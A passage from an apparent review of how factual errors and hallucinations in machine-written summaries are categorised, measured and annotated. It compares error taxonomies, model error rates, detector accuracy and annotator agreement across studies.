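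Agreement depended on which distinctions annotators had to make. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.749 when they separated only consistent from unwanted summaries. It was 0.679 with benign as a third class, and 0.582 when "questionable" was the third class and benign summaries counted as consistent. Annotators had more trouble agreeing on what was questionable than on what was benign, although Bao and colleagues regard agreement on both as low. All three figures were calculated after a second round, in which annotators discussed their differences, and in the first round alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

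### How benign additions change a ranking

The next table gives the percentage of each model's summaries that count as hallucinated under each of three rules, with the model's rank in brackets. Rank 1 has the lowest percentage.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 (1) | 53.3 (1) | 66.7 (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0 (2) | 53.3 (1) | 61.3 (1) |
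| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0 (3) | 54.7 (3) | 68.0 (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0 (3) | 61.3 (4) | 82.7 (7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3 (5) | 66.7 (6) | 77.3 (5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0 (6) | 64.0 (5) | 69.3 (4) |
| Phi-3 mini | 65.3 (7) | 74.7 (7) | 80.0 (6) |
| Command R | 68.0 (8) | 84.0 (10) | 92.0 (10) |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3 (9) | 77.3 (8) | 84.0 (8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3 (10) | 78.7 (9) | 85.3 (9) |

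Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties with Llama 3.1 70B for third place when only unwanted hallucinations count, but falls to fourth when questionable ones are included and seventh when benign ones are added too. In 16 of its 75 summaries, the most serious hallucination annotators found was benign, compared with 6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer who wanted no outside material in summaries would therefore have had good reason to avoid Claude.

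Small differences in rank mean little because each summary accounts for 1.3 percentage points. Claude's lead over Gemini in the middle column is only two summaries, though Claude's 16 benign cases are harder to dismiss as chance.

These percentages don't describe summaries in general. Bao and colleagues chose passages with many summaries that existing hallucination detectors disagreed about, and some passages in the underlying collection were designed to trick models. One such passage mentions the song "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and the album *Hourglass* by James Taylor, and GPT-4o put Disclosure's song on Taylor's album. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them.

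The selection also helps explain why automatic detectors did so badly. For this test, Bao and colleagues counted benign additions as acceptable and questionable ones as hallucinations. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, not far above chance. For most detectors, the most common mistake was labeling an unwanted hallucination as consistent with the source, so harmless additions were not their main problem.

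Some models hallucinated more when the passage was short. Bao and colleagues looked at a sample of these cases and found that models often padded the summary with outside information. Much of this information was difficult to verify even with other sources, so it was hard to label as true or false.

### Five 2026 models against human references

More recent evidence comes from Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, who compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. They used five collections:

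- CNNSum: Chinese web novels
- SciNews: research papers, with news articles for the general public as the reference summaries
- DiverseSumm: groups of news articles about the same event
- VISTA: recorded scientific talks, with the papers' abstracts as the references
- EurLexSum: EU legislation in 24 languages

For 1,820 of the sources, three crowd workers scored the human summary and the five machine summaries from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. They did not know who had written which summary. Of the 787 people who took the qualifying test, 167 passed.

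Raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than human ones on coherence. Agreement among raters on faithfulness was between 0.72 and 0.78 (Krippendorff's alpha), though Liu and colleagues had reminded raters of the guidelines whenever agreement fell below 0.70 and excluded those who differed too much from the rest.

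Under this study's guidelines, raters were to check each claim against the source first, then use outside references for general knowledge that the source presupposes. A rater could therefore give full marks for faithfulness to a summary that added true background of this kind. A strict definition of faithfulness, which requires the source to support every claim, would not allow this.

The models might have benefited from having already seen the published reference summaries, so Liu and colleagues also commissioned 120 new human summaries. The writers received the same instructions as the models and could consult outside works but not AI tools. On every collection, the new summaries outscored the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness by a wider margin than the originals had. On SciNews, for example, the margin in faithfulness rose from 0.37 to 0.45 points.

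### Checking against the source or against the web

Liu and colleagues then measured accuracy with four existing automatic methods. Each splits a summary into small claims, looks for evidence and calculates roughly what share of the claims the evidence supports. In the main test, the evidence could come from either the source or web pages. On average, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on a scale from 0 to 1.

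In a second test, they turned off the web search, so that only the source counted. These are the averages over the four methods:

| Collection | Human summaries | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | 0.843 | 0.771–0.789 |
| SciNews | 0.689 | 0.724–0.752 |
| DiverseSumm | 0.816 | 0.737–0.763 |
| VISTA | 0.798 | 0.721–0.748 |
| EurLexSum | 0.850 | 0.779–0.803 |

People still scored highest on four collections, but all five models overtook them on SciNews. With web evidence restored, the human score on SciNews recovered to about the same level as on the other four collections.

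Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the task. Explaining a research paper to the public requires adding background that the paper's intended readers already know. A check against the source alone counts that background as unsupported, even when it is accurate. The explanation fits the data well, since SciNews is the only one of the five collections that pairs specialist papers with articles for non-specialists.

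However, the SciNews references are published news articles, so a web search could find the article itself or other coverage based on the same press release. The checker might then confirm a claim using the article it came from, or a near copy. Some of the recovery could come from such matches rather than independent evidence, and a model's newly written claims would not have this advantage.

### Do people add context while models fabricate?

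Liu and colleagues go further and argue that, in general, human writers more often add outside material as deliberate context, while models more often fabricate it. If so, checking summaries only against the source would be systematically unfair to human writers. Their results are consistent with this claim but don't establish it.

Nobody sorted the additions into context and fabrication. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, extracted and checked the claims for all four methods. A low score means only that the checker did not find support for some claims, so we can't tell from it whether a writer meant to provide context, or whether an unsupported claim came from outside the source or from a misreading of it.

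The instructions also differed. For four of the five collections, the prompt included an explicit rule against adding information absent from the source. A model that followed this rule would add no helpful context, so any remaining additions would tend to be mistakes. Only the SciNews prompt invited explanation, including short definitions of technical terms. The journalists who wrote the original SciNews articles had no such prompt and could use whatever they knew.

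The 120 new summaries would allow a fairer comparison because people and models had the same instructions. However, Liu and colleagues report only ratings for them, not claim-by-claim checks.

Their case study offers little support for the idea that models mainly invent details. They asked the five models for an abstract of the paper itself and found eight errors. Most were garbled versions of something in the paper, such as eight linguistic measures instead of seven, or Cohen's kappa instead of Krippendorff's alpha. A couple were closer to invention, including a range of scores for one method that the paper never gives for it. But the case study covered only one paper, and the prompt had again forbidden claims beyond the text.

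A direct test would apply Cao and colleagues' procedure to current summaries written by people and models from the same instructions. Annotators would mark each addition and check it against sources other than the reference. This would show how often people's and models' additions were true, though annotators would still have to decide which true additions a reader would want.

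## Finer error types and how their mix has changed

Readers care whether an added detail is true, but developers also need to know what kind of mistake a false detail is. A summary can name the wrong person, attach the right person to the wrong event, or put two real events in the wrong order. Several research groups have defined finer error types to distinguish these mistakes. Their counts show that language models make a different mix of mistakes from earlier systems.

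### FRANK's seven types

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) bases its list of error types on the semantic frame, an idea from linguistics. A frame describes an event, relation or state by its predicate (usually a verb) and its participants. Some parts of a frame are essential to the meaning. If the verb is "closed", for example, these include who closed what. Other parts, such as the time and place, only describe the circumstances.

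The examples in this table apply FRANK's types to the Forth Bridge article.

| Level | Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic frame | Predicate | The action or relation | "High winds destroyed the Forth Bridge" |
| Semantic frame | Entity | A main participant, or something said about it | "High winds closed Dalmeny station" |
| Semantic frame | Circumstance | The time, place, manner or similar | "High winds closed the bridge at 11 a.m." |
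| Discourse | Coreference | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | "Engineers checked the track. They travelled by bus instead." |
| Discourse | Link | The order of events, or what caused what | "Engineers checked the track after the first train crossed" |
| Content | Out of article | The article does not contain the information | "The bridge opened in 1890" |
| Content | Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | "The bridge trains closed have wind" |

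A detail can be true and still be an out-of-article error. Pagnoni and colleagues think a summary should contain only what a reader can deduce from the article, so they count the opening date as an error, even though PolyTope has no category for it. They also count bad grammar as an error, because nobody can check a meaningless sentence against the source, but they ignore minor slips.

The researchers took 250 articles from each of CNN/DailyMail and XSum, with summaries by five systems for CNN/DailyMail and four for XSum, 2,250 in all. Three crowd workers read each of the 4,942 summary sentences in context, decided whether it was factual and, if not, chose one or more error types. Workers had to score above 85% on a qualifying test, and the researchers kept testing them with planted errors. In an earlier pilot, workers had rated whole summaries on a scale, but they agreed less and their ratings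 didn't show where the errors were.

The workers agreed more on whether a sentence was wrong than on the type of error. Fleiss's kappa was 0.58 for the first decision and 0.39 for the second, even though Pagnoni and colleagues calculated the second figure on sentences that all three workers had judged wrong, which were presumably the clearest cases.

### Two collections with different mistakes

On CNN/DailyMail, 43% of the summaries had at least one factual error, most often a wrong entity or a faulty reference. On XSum, 92% did, most often out-of-article content or a wrong entity. The frequent out-of-article content fits Maynez and colleagues' finding that systems trained on XSum's reference summaries learn to add facts.

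FRANK reports no discourse errors in XSum summaries. Pagnoni and colleagues attribute this to the summaries being single sentences, but that can't be the whole reason. Their own example of a link error, in which scientists complete human trials of a vaccine and then sequence the virus, is also a single sentence.

A list of error types that suits one set of summaries can include types that rarely occur in another. *FRSUM* (2022), which describes a method for making summarisers more faithful, uses FRANK's types but merges coreference, link and grammar errors into "other" because they seldom appear. In FRANK's CNN/DailyMail summaries, though, coreference errors were one of the two most common types.

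On CNN/DailyMail, errors appeared in 74% of the summaries by the plain sequence-to-sequence model, 62% of those by Bottom-Up and 26% of those by the pointer-generator. The rates for the pre-trained systems BART and BERTSum were 27% and 23%. The pre-trained systems improved mostly on predicates, entities and circumstances, and discourse errors made up a larger share of their remaining errors.

An error type can make up a larger share of all errors without becoming more common. Suppose one system makes 60 entity errors and 10 coreference errors, and its successor makes 20 entity errors but still 10 coreference errors. The share of coreference errors rises from 14% to 33% only because entity errors fell. The same can happen in any comparison of error mixes below.

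BART's figure is surprisingly high, given that PolyTope's annotators found only two factual errors in 150 BART summaries. PolyTope has no category for pronouns that refer to the wrong person or for events in the wrong order, so its annotators may have passed over mistakes that FRANK's workers had instructions to look for. The studies also used different articles and different kinds of annotators, and nobody has established how much each difference contributed to the gap.

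### Four types to replace the others

To compare such studies, Tang and colleagues combined nine collections of annotated summaries into one, called AggreFact. Four of the nine had error types detailed enough to translate into a common scheme: FRANK, the XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues, *CLIFF*, and a set by Goyal and Durrett. The common scheme has two choices. The error is intrinsic or extrinsic, and it is in a noun phrase or in a predicate:

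| | Noun phrase | Predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic (misuses words from the source) | "**Engineers** travelled by bus" | "The station café **closed**" |
| Extrinsic (brings in words from elsewhere) | "**Brunel** checked the track" | "Engineers **repaired** the track" |

There are two extra labels, one intrinsic and one extrinsic, for cases where annotators had marked an entire sentence.

The XSum annotations and *CLIFF* already separate intrinsic from extrinsic errors, so software only had to check whether the marked words included a predicate. FRANK was harder to convert. Tang and colleagues mapped its entity and out-of-article errors to extrinsic noun phrases, its predicate and grammar errors to extrinsic predicates, its circumstance and coreference errors to intrinsic noun phrases, and all other errors to intrinsic predicates.

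This rule misclassifies FRANK's own example of an entity error. The article reports that regulators approved an Ebola vaccine and mentions a COVID-19 vaccine still in development. The summary reports that the COVID-19 vaccine was approved. Since the article mentions that vaccine, the error is intrinsic, but the mapping labels it extrinsic. Tang and colleagues noticed the general problem when they inspected 30 summaries from each of three collections. They judged the mapping over 90% accurate overall and least accurate for FRANK.

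Tang and colleagues also found 100 summaries that two studies had labelled differently on the simpler question of whether the summary was consistent with its article, and they settled each case themselves. In 98 cases, the two studies were FRANK and the one by Maynez and colleagues. FRANK contains 1,000 XSum summaries, so the two sets of annotators disagreed on roughly one in ten. But both had rejected about 90% of the summaries, so labels assigned at random at those rates would have disagreed on only about 16%.

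The two studies differed far more on error types, reporting very different proportions of extrinsic noun phrases and intrinsic predicates for the same XSum summaries. Goyal and Durrett found more intrinsic errors in BART's XSum summaries, while *CLIFF* reported more extrinsic noun phrases.

With all the collections pooled, the mix of error types hardly changed from one generation of systems to the next. About half the errors on CNN/DailyMail were extrinsic, with a slightly lower share for newer systems. On XSum, the share was about 70% for every generation. The slight decrease on CNN/DailyMail is weak evidence of a trend, because the labels depend so much on who assigned them. The difference between the two collections is more believable, because it matches how their reference summaries were created.

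### Newer errors are harder to detect

The mix of error types looked stable, but automatic detectors were less accurate on the newer systems' CNN/DailyMail summaries. This table lists the best detector in AggreFact for each generation of systems and its balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Systems that wrote the summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Older systems, such as the pointer-generator | QAFactEval, 80.3 | SummaC-Conv, 67.5 |
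| Early Transformers | SummaC-ZS, 76.5 | ChatGPT with a five-star scale, 70.6 |
| BART, PEGASUS and T5 | SummaC-Conv, 70.3 | DAE, 73.1 |

QAFactEval, which generates questions and compares answers, scored 80.3% on CNN/DailyMail summaries from the oldest systems but 61.6% on those from the newest. Tang and colleagues attribute such drops to newer systems rarely making the obvious mistakes, such as repetition, that older ones made. Scores on XSum did not fall consistently. DAE, which checks grammatical relations between words one at a time, has no XSum score for the first two generations because its developers had trained it on those annotations.

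Older systems wrote about 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries, so a detector can get a good overall score by finding mistakes that current systems no longer make. Even within a single generation of systems, the ranking of detectors depends on how their pass marks are set. The scores above use a separate pass mark for each detector on each collection of annotations. When each detector has a single pass mark for all the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, SummaC-Conv drops to 61.0% and QuestEval, another question-based method, comes first with 70.2%.

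### Opinions, possibilities and other trouble with dialogue

A news article mostly has one narrator. In a meeting or an interview, several people give opinions, contradict each other and talk about what might happen, which creates new ways for a summary to go wrong. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TofuEval*, studied summaries of 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings. A language model proposed three topics for each transcript, and five models, the best known of which was GPT-3.5-Turbo, summarised the transcript with a focus on each topic. Professional linguistic annotators judged 3,966 sentences and explained in writing what was wrong with the inconsistent ones. The researchers then sorted those sentences into seven types:

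| Type | In the transcript | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic information | Nothing about President Obama wanting procurement reform | Obama has called for it |
| Misreferencing | The planned replacement for a fleet is late and over budget | The current fleet is late and over budget |
| Opinion stated as fact | One speaker thinks airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves | Airlines have forfeited that right |
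| Reasoning error | Three carmakers will cut 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 jobs | They will cut 300,000 jobs in total |
| Tense or modality error | A judge's ruling could let students graduate | The judge has allowed it |
| Contradiction | Experts accept that airlines can't control the weather | Experts disagree with the airlines about this |
| Nuanced meaning shift | A trial will resume on Monday | It will begin on Monday |

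Modality concerns words such as "may" and "must". FRANK would treat a modality error as a wrong circumstance, but that label doesn't show that the error is serious because the summary presents a possibility as a fact.

An opinion stated as fact is easy to miss because every word of the claim may be in the source. Recognising one also takes some judgement. The Forth Bridge article cites the rail operator as its source for the closure, and a summary can probably leave out "the rail operator said" because the operator was reporting an event. If the operator had said that the closure was unavoidable, that would be an opinion, and dropping the attribution would be an error.

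The last type is less useful because "nuanced" describes how small the change is, and "begin" would count as a wrong predicate in FRANK. It could also count as a contradiction, since a trial that resumes on Monday doesn't begin that day.

The models did worse when the transcript barely covered the topic. For council meetings, an average of 14.4% of sentences about main topics were inconsistent across the five models, compared with 27.8% for marginal topics. For interviews, the figures were 17.5% and 27.8%. On marginal topics, most models added extrinsic information, a form of hallucination. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this much less. It often added off-topic material from the transcript instead, which counts here as unnecessary detail, and occasionally noted that the topic wasn't discussed.

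### Plausible guesses about the speakers

Readers of dialogue also tend to infer who the speakers are. In an example from *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024), Peyton has been asking Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." A language model's summary calls Peyton Cameron's daughter, which is a reasonable guess, but the word "honey" isn't enough to confirm it.

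Ferracane and colleagues call this type of error circumstantial inference and explain it with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Transcripts therefore often leave out what everyone present already knows, such as how family members are related. A summary that correctly states the relationship is more useful to an outsider. Ferracane and colleagues accept such guesses in summaries of casual conversation but point out that inferring diabetes from a patient's talk about blood sugar is more consequential.

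GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, summarized short conversations, and two linguists marked unsupported passages in the summaries. One of the researchers, also a linguist, then assigned the error types and did the same for BART's summaries.

| Share of errors | Language models | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial inference | About 38% | 1% |
| Logical errors, such as wrong order or wrong negation | 17% | Over 50% |

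The language models made more of these inferences, which rose from 1% to 38% of errors. Without an increase in inferences, all other errors would have had to become about 60 times rarer to produce that rise. But about 23% of GPT-4's summaries still had an inconsistency, and Alpaca's had them more often than BART's.

The language models also made different kinds of reference errors from BART. In BART's summaries, 95% of these errors were pronouns or nouns that referred to the wrong person. In the language models' summaries, 58% were misattributions, in which the summary credits a statement or fact to the wrong source.

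One person assigned all the types, so there is no measure of how far others would agree on the 38%. The border is also a matter of degree, because a summary may contain anything a reader can infer from the source. Some annotators might consider the daughter a safe inference and leave it unmarked, while others would mark even harmless additions. Ferracane and colleagues count "Joe Biden" as an error when the speaker says only "Biden", but FaithBench treats a very similar substitution as benign.

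### Mostly misread, seldom invented

The best evidence on language models' news summaries comes from *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which tests for hallucination in nine tasks. In one task, 14 models summarised 1,278 CNN/DailyMail articles. GPT-3.5 then split each summary into separate statements and checked whether the article supported each one.

The researchers classified by hand 100 statements that this procedure had rejected, all from the ten models that did best on the task. They left out ambiguous cases and those where GPT-3.5 had split the summary badly. Of the 100 errors, 83 were intrinsic and 17 extrinsic. The 95% confidence interval for the extrinsic share is about 11% to 26%.

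One small model, OLMo 7B, accounted for 11 of the 17, and the other nine models together accounted for six. Ravichander and colleagues coded 50 more of OLMo's errors and found that 46% were extrinsic. Nearly a third of those extrinsic errors added something about time, such as a date. They also searched OLMo's training data for the added facts and found no evidence of them in the documents they sampled, so the model had apparently not just copied them from its training data.

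They sorted the intrinsic errors by FRANK's types. Wrong entities and predicates were common, and grammatical errors had almost disappeared.

The extrinsic share of 17% is far below the half that AggreFact reports for earlier systems on the same news collection. This suggests that the better language models rarely add outside facts to a news summary and more often misstate what the article says. But the two shares aren't fully comparable, because AggreFact counts errors that people found, while the HALoGEN sample includes only statements that GPT-3.5 had already rejected. GPT-3.5 may miss some types of error more often than others.

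### Why the error rates vary so much

Published rates for language models range from 2% to well over 20%, partly because researchers count different things in different texts.

| Who measured it | Texts | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichander and colleagues | CNN/DailyMail articles | GPT-3.5 | 2% of statements |
| Ravichander and colleagues | CNN/DailyMail articles | GPT-4 | 3% of statements |
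| *TofuEval* | Council meetings, main topics | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4% of sentences, 11% of summaries |
| *TofuEval* | Interviews, main topics | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 9% of sentences, 22% of summaries |
| Ferracane and colleagues | Short conversations | GPT-4 | About 23% of summaries |

The same summaries can have a much higher error rate per summary than per statement. If each summary makes eight statements, and each statement has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, about 22% of summaries (1 − 0.97⁸) will contain at least one error.

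The lowest rates are also the least certain. In a check of 100 statements, GPT-3.5 disagreed with a person on nine. A method that is wrong 9% of the time can separate GPT-4 from Alpaca 7B, which had a rate of 70%, but can't show whether GPT-4's true rate is 1% or 5%.

All the models in the table date from 2023. In the 2026 comparison with human writers, the sources did not support 20% to 28% of the newer models' claims. The later texts were much harder to summarise than a single CNN story, and the rates include true background information missing from the sources, so they don't show that models have become ten times less reliable since GPT-4. They also don't show which types of error the models made.

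### Order and cause in long fiction

Summaries of long novels can contain a kind of error that rarely arises in a one-sentence news summary. *LongNovel* (2026) collects summaries based on 29 Chinese novels and chapters of English books, with passages of up to about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It sorts errors into eight types: wrong entities, wrong numbers, wrong relationships, wrong events, reversed meanings, wrong order, wrong causes, and invented events.

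Its test set can't show how often models make these mistakes, because half of the 600 summaries contain hallucinations by design. Models made some of these errors on their own, but the researchers had models insert others into correct summaries to keep the types roughly balanced.

Some types of error are harder to find than others. GPT-5.2 caught 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events, and errors of order and cause tended to be the hardest for every model tested. This is probably because a reader can check a number against one passage, whereas events in the wrong order may each be correct when checked alone. To notice the mistake, a reader has to find both events in the source, possibly hundreds of pages apart, and compare their positions.

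People had less trouble identifying the errors. Two annotators validated 204 of the test summaries, and their kappa was 0.82 for errors of order and higher for several other types. But they saw each faulty summary beside a correct one, which makes the difference much easier to spot.

### What a type label adds

An error's type can point to its cause. The rise in extrinsic information on marginal topics in *TofuEval* suggests that models add outside material when a user asks about something the source barely covers. To reduce this, a developer could let the model answer that the source doesn't cover the topic. Neither that option nor giving the model access to an encyclopaedia would help much with intrinsic errors, where the model has the right information and misuses it.

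Error types may also help in training detectors. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) had language models plant errors of six of FRANK's types (all except grammar) in correct summaries, then trained small models on the results. Training raised the average score of one model, based on Qwen3-8B, from 72.5 to 83.7 across six tests that check only whether a source supports a text. A version trained on the same examples with only the labels "hallucinated" and "no error" did worse. The full version also learned to cite evidence, explain each error and correct it, so the types may not account for all of the difference.

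Dividing errors into finer types makes some types rare, so scores on them are imprecise. The test set by Bai and colleagues has 519 examples, of which 21 contain entity errors. GPT-4o named the type correctly in 13 of the 21, or 62% (95% confidence interval 41% to 79%). DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 15, a lead of almost ten percentage points that comes from two examples.

Larger gaps are more convincing. Among 30 errors in the link between statements, GPT-4o classified none correctly and OpenAI's o3 classified one, while the two models that Bai and colleagues trained classified 26 and 27. GPT-4o may still have noticed some of these errors, because an answer counted only if it gave the right type. A model that noticed an error but called it a wrong predicate got no credit.

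The same problem affects people's labels. Because many of FRANK's examples have several error types at once, Bai and colleagues scored their main comparison on FRANK only by whether the detector flagged an error. When they scored the types, their Qwen-based model averaged 39% on FRANK, compared with 92% on their own test. The 39% somewhat understates the model's performance, because it tends to give one type where FRANK may have two or three. But its score for out-of-article errors was 97% on their own test and 11% on FRANK, so the category may well cover different things in the two.

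FRANK's definitions allow either of two labels for the reopening time in the Forth Bridge summary. "2 p.m." is the wrong time, which makes it a circumstance error, and it appears nowhere in the article, which makes it an out-of-article error. If one study's guidelines call for the first label and another's call for the second, their percentages will differ even when the annotators have marked the same words. Tang and colleagues found it easier to translate collections with marked words than FRANK's labels for whole sentences. Later researchers therefore have a better chance of re-sorting a study's errors by a different rule if the study publishes the marked words.

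## How far annotators agree and what they miss

Published error counts depend on which mistakes the annotators noticed as well as which categories they used. A tired annotator might miss "2 p.m." in the Forth Bridge summary. Another might notice it but feel that one wrong time doesn't spoil an otherwise good text. Such oversights and differences of opinion can arise at every stage of annotation, from hiring annotators to converting their ratings into a yes or a no.

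### Hiring and training

Crowdsourcing sites let researchers select workers by their track record. For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues required at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%. For QAGS, a set of factual-consistency labels described in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, workers needed only 1,000 approved tasks, but they also had to spend at least 30 seconds on each summary, briefly explain each decision, and correctly judge two planted sentences, one copied from the article and one that garbled two of the article's sentences. Workers who passed these checks earned $1.00 per summary, and those who failed earned $0.15.

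Such checks catch carelessness better than misunderstanding. Fabbri and colleagues had three experts rate the same summaries as the crowd workers, under the same instructions. These are the average scores, out of 5, for three summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover:

| Summary | Consistency, experts | Consistency, crowd | Fluency, experts | Fluency, crowd |
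|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Has the incident "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Correct, but stutters ("camera camera camera") | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The crowd workers gave the summary with a factual error a higher consistency score than the correct one with the stutter. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that workers formed an overall impression and let it affect their scores on all four scales. Across the collection, the crowd's scores barely correlated with the experts'. The crowd workers still agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did at first, which can happen when people misunderstand a scale in the same way.

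Low agreement is usually addressed by training the annotators. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual test set, reports an average kappa of 0.83 between pairs of native speakers who had attended a training session and received a written protocol with examples of each error type. But these annotators compared an original text with an edited version of it, so they knew roughly where to look, and their high agreement can't be due to training alone.

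### Whole summaries or single clauses

The next decision is how much text each label should cover. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 had people evaluate the long summaries, and in 37 of those, the evaluators judged the whole summary at once.

Krishna and colleagues then tried both methods on the same 120 summaries, with three annotators per summary. In one method, annotators rated the faithfulness of the whole summary. In the other, they judged whether each clause was faithful, and each annotator's score was the share of clauses they accepted. The table gives the average standard deviation between annotators' scores on a 100-point scale.

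| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with long copied passages blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The smaller spread makes systems easier to compare, although both methods ranked them in the same order. The smaller spread doesn't prove that annotators agreed about the errors, since two people can reject different clauses and give the same score.

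Labelling every clause is expensive, so Krishna and colleagues tested labelling a random half. The resulting scores ranked summaries much as the full labels did (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between annotators grew by 30% to 40%. Labelling half the clauses may be enough to compare systems with many errors, but it isn't enough to certify a single summary, because a random half will miss a single wrong clause half the time.

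Annotators also differ in how they divide a text into units. In *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries* (2021), three evaluators picked out the facts in sentences, and two of them split the sentences more finely than the third. As a result, their raw counts of facts agreed poorly, although the scores calculated from those counts agreed well. A study that reports "errors per summary" should therefore define the units before counting begins.

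### Looking for evidence

Annotators can accept a claim after finding one passage that supports it, but they have to search the whole source before rejecting it as unsupported. They may reject a correct detail if they stop searching too early, or accept a false one if they find the right words in the wrong context.

Highlighting the relevant passages of a story did not make annotators more accurate at judging its summary in a test by Krishna and colleagues. The researchers planted 50 errors, such as swapped names and negations, in clauses from human-written summaries of stories about 5,000 words long. Annotators judged these and 50 unaltered clauses, and were correct on 93% without highlights and 92% with them, whether software or the researchers had chosen the passages. Software highlights cut the median time for each of the first five clauses from 116 to 85 seconds, but annotators got to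 know the story as they worked, and over the full task they were slower with the highlights (48 seconds per clause against 41).

All the annotators who answered a questionnaire had used keyword search, and most said they had needed to read the entire source. One found searching less helpful for emotions and for words with synonyms. Planted name swaps are probably easier to find by keyword than many errors that models make, so 93% may be too high.

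Annotators' judgments also depend on which source text researchers give them. XSum's articles lack their opening sentences, and QAGS workers struggled to identify errors without them, so the QAGS researchers put each sentence back at the top of its article. The year 2016 in the Zac Goldsmith reference, which Maynez and colleagues called a hallucination, would count as supported with the opening sentence restored. *TRUE* reports that 48.5% of the QAGS summaries from XSum are consistent, compared with 10.2% of those that Maynez and colleagues collected. QAGS used BART, a later model, but the restored sentences probably explain some of the gap.

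### The same rating a week later

An annotator who has found the evidence may still not know whether it warrants a rating of 3 or 4. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowd workers to repeat their ratings after a week, without telling them in advance. On average, a worker's second rating differed from the first by 0.92 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

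The main experiment compared ratings with a forced choice. Crowd workers read 100 articles from each of CNN/DailyMail and XSum, along with four systems' summaries of each article. They either rated every summary for factual consistency or picked the most and least consistent of the four. Alpha measures agreement about individual summaries, while split-half reliability measures agreement about the systems by correlating their results across two independent groups of annotations.

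| Protocol | CNN/DailyMail alpha | CNN/DailyMail split-half | XSum alpha | XSum split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best and worst of four | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst, plus the size of the difference | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, workers gave most summaries a 4 or a 5, which left little room to show differences. Asking workers to choose between summaries instead of rating them helped a lot. On XSum, rating worked about as well as choosing, perhaps because the summaries varied more in quality. But with only four systems, a single weak one can produce a high split-half figure. BERTSUM averaged 2.79 on XSum, while the other three averaged 3.29 to 3.43.

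Tang and colleagues argue that agreement about systems matters more than agreement about individual summaries, because the usual aim is to find the best system. That is reasonable for ranking systems, but a forced choice can't give an error rate, because the best of four summaries may still contain a fabrication and the worst may only be vague. Counting fabricated or unnecessary details requires labels for individual summaries or spans, and the alphas for individual summaries are low under every protocol here.

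### Discussion or a vote

When labels differ, researchers can ask the annotators to reconsider. SummEval's experts reconsidered scores that were more than 2 points apart, which raised their alpha from 0.41 to 0.71. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports a similar rise, from 0.70 to 0.86, and attributes part of it to more detailed guidelines on how to judge importance.

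Second rounds correct obvious mistakes, but an expert who sees two colleagues' scores may also move towards them without being persuaded, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. The agreement figure of 0.71, like FaithBench's figures, comes from annotators who had compared their judgements, so three new annotators working alone would probably agree less.

Annotators usually agree less about importance than about accuracy. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) calculates an alpha of 0.80 on consistency and 0.41 on relevance for SummEval's human ratings. The gap is smaller in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), which reports 0.84 for factuality and 0.76 for relevance in meeting summaries.

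The alternative to discussion is a vote, which keeps the judgements independent but can overrule the one person who found a well-hidden error.

### From ratings to yes or no

Researchers who test automatic fact-checkers usually want a single label per summary, consistent or inconsistent. *TRUE* converts the older annotations like this:

- **SummEval:** a summary is consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. A single 4 makes it inconsistent.
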